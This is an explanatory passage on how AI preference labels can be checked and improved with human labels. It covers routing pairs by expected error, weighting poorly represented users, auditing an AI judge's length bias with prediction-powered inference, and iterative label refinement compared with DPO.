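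The cost of the rule depends on how often the judge's verdict changes. GPT-4's verdict changed on 35% of pairs in a deliberately hard test by Zheng and colleagues. Collecting three human votes on each of those pairs would take 1.05 labels for every pair in the dataset, slightly more than having one person label everything. If the verdict changed on 10% of pairs, the rule would need 0.3 labels per pair. For training data, asking one person instead of three would cut the cost by two-thirds, and training would average out much of the extra noise.

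An AI judge may change its verdict when the order of two answers is swapped because the answers are about equally good, and a human label may then add little. Sending only the pairs with changed verdicts to human annotators also misses any pair on which the judge is confidently wrong in both orders.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, look for confident mistakes by comparing a cheap judge with stronger models. If the cheap judge gives answer A a probability p of being preferred, and the stronger models give it an average probability s, the expected error in the cheap label is

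expected error = s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p²

If the cheap judge gives A a 50% chance (p = 0.5), the expected error is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. If both it and the stronger models give A a 90% chance, the expected error is 0.09. But if the judge gives A a 90% chance and the stronger models give it 20%, the expected error is 0.65. The method sends this last pair to a person first, although a rule based on the judge's own uncertainty would have skipped it. The method still can't find mistakes that all the models share.

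### Whose preferences need a human label?

The "right" label can also differ between users. The cheap judge of Ding and colleagues uses a description of a person to predict what they would prefer, and it is more accurate for some people than for others. Choosing pairs only by expected error would give the best average, but it could leave a few people badly represented.

Their method, WAPA, therefore gives extra weight to people whose preferences the labels currently represent poorly. In one of the main settings, a pair from someone whose labels score 0.7 for accuracy counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally uncertain pair from someone whose labels score 0.9. The developer can also give a chosen group more weight. For an educational assistant, the developer might favour students who want guiding questions over those who want a quick answer.

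With true labels for 20% of pairs, this setting closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on true ones. The trained models also predicted preferences, including those of people not in the training data, better than models whose true labels went to random pairs or to the pairs the judge was least sure about.

The people in this training test were fictional, however, and their synthetic preferences were more consistent than real people's would be. The cheap judge was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, much weaker than Qwen3.8-Max, one of the models that helped choose the pairs. A developer with access to a model that strong could use it as the judge, which would probably leave a smaller gap for human labels to close.

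Human labels can also improve AI labels on other pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that finds human-labelled pairs similar to the one being labelled and shows them to several AI judges as examples before they vote. The similarity may matter, since agreement with people fell from 77.4% to 69.8% when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gave its judge the same eight examples for every pair of summaries.

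Other systems decide how many labels to buy as well as where to get them. According to *JABER* (2026), QUORUM divides a fixed budget between people and language models and can buy several judgments of the same item. JABER's own method starts with an existing label and chooses which check to run next, allowing for biases that annotators share.

### Auditing 400 pairs out of 10,000

A random sample of human labels can reveal a bias that routing misses. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 64% of them. To find out whether this reflects a bias, the developer picks 400 pairs at random and has people label them without seeing the judge's choices. On these pairs, people prefer the longer answer 55% of the time and the judge prefers it 64% of the time. The developer can then correct the judge's rate on the other 9,600 pairs, which is also 64%:

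corrected rate = judge's rate on the other pairs − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

= 64% − (64% − 55%) = 55%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which in simpler notation is

variance = j(1 − j) / n + (d − (j − h)²) / m

Here j is the judge's rate, h is the human rate, d is the share of pairs on which the judge and the humans disagree, n is the 9,600 pairs without human labels and m is the 400 with them. If d is 30%, the 95% margin of error is 5.4 points. The judge's preference for longer answers is therefore probably real, but its size could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points.

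In this case, the 400 human labels alone would have given a slightly more precise estimate than combining them with the judge's labels did. The estimate from human labels alone is 55%, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Adding the judge's labels helps only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than about 25% of these pairs. At 10% disagreement, the margin would fall to 3.1 points.

A 30% rate of disagreement with human annotators is realistic for AI preference labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that a language model's labels matched human ones on 68.3% of comparisons between chatbots.

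The developer can get some benefit from a weak judge by giving its labels less weight:

tuned rate = people's rate on the sample + λ · (judge's rate on the other pairs − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction above, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The best value in this example is about 0.39, which reduces the margin to 4.5 points. Suppose the judge had picked the longer answer in 67% of the sample and 64% elsewhere. The sample would seem to contain slightly too many good long answers, so the tuned estimate would fall from 55% to 53.8%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks models using similar weights, which drop to nearly zero where the judge adds little information.

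An older correction estimates how often the judge is right when people prefer the longer answer and when they prefer the shorter one, then solves for the true rate. It also gives 55% here, but with a margin of 11.8 points. Like the correction for random flips, it divides by a number that shrinks as the judge gets worse, which magnifies sampling error. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise.

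These calculations don't work on pairs that a router has picked for being difficult unless the developer corrects for that selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking* does this with the same inverse-propensity weights that search engineers use for clicks. It is easier to set aside part of the budget for labelling random pairs. At a dollar per label, the audit of 400 pairs costs $400.

### What an audit leaves uncorrected

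An audit corrects the measured rate but not the individual labels. In the example, the judge disagrees with people on about 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs. It picks the longer answer against their preference in about 1,950 of these and the shorter one in about 1,050. The difference of 900 pairs produces the nine-point bias, but the audit doesn't identify which pairs the judge labelled differently from people.

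Randomly reversing 900 of the judge's choices would make the labels less accurate. People would agree with the judge on about 4,450 of the 6,400 pairs in which it picked the longer answer, so reversing a random 900 of the 6,400 would correct about 274 labels and spoil about 626. The longer answer would then be chosen at the right rate overall, but the number of wrong labels would rise from 3,000 to about 3,350.

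A developer can use the audit to choose a fix, such as changing the judge's instructions, discarding pairs that differ greatly in length, or buying human labels for those pairs. A second audit of new random pairs would show whether the fix worked. In medicine, law and employment, where a biased model could do serious harm, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* recommends treating labels from trained human experts as the standard.

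### Using comparisons to repair the training data

Developers can also use human comparisons to improve the example answers that a model learns to imitate before preference training. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, with unreliable examples and comparisons. In most of their experiments, a small model supplied both, and a larger model trained on them.

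The larger model made fewer mistakes than the examples it had imitated, but several rounds of DPO on the unreliable comparisons improved it little or not at all. DPO worked on the mathematics task when the researchers replaced these comparisons with perfectly accurate ones. The problem seems to be β, the setting that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With a low β, the model learned the errors in the comparisons, while a high β kept it from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from the examples.

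Their alternative, iterative label refinement, works in rounds:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it can't simply repeat the errors there.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the annotator prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the data per round.
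5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples.

Suppose the new answer would fix an error in 15% of cases and introduce one in another 15%. Replacing every old answer would leave the number of errors unchanged. An annotator who compares the two answers and is right 70% of the time would accept 10.5% as fixes and 4.5% as new errors, so the share of correct examples would rise by six percentage points. The comparisons are necessary, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without them.

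Refinement beat DPO in all four settings with simulated annotators. In a later test with people, annotators had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 examples and up to a minute for each comparison. One person had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps, and another chose the model's correct explanation to replace it. After two rounds of 1,000 comparisons for each method, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had improved more with refinement than with DPO, as judged by GPT-4o.

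The study compared refinement only with DPO, so training with a separate reward model might have done better. The time limits seem to have affected the writing more than the comparisons, since the results resembled simulations with poor examples and accurate comparisons. People chose the model's new answers less often in the second round, perhaps because the answers had become harder to judge or were no longer much better than the ones they would replace.
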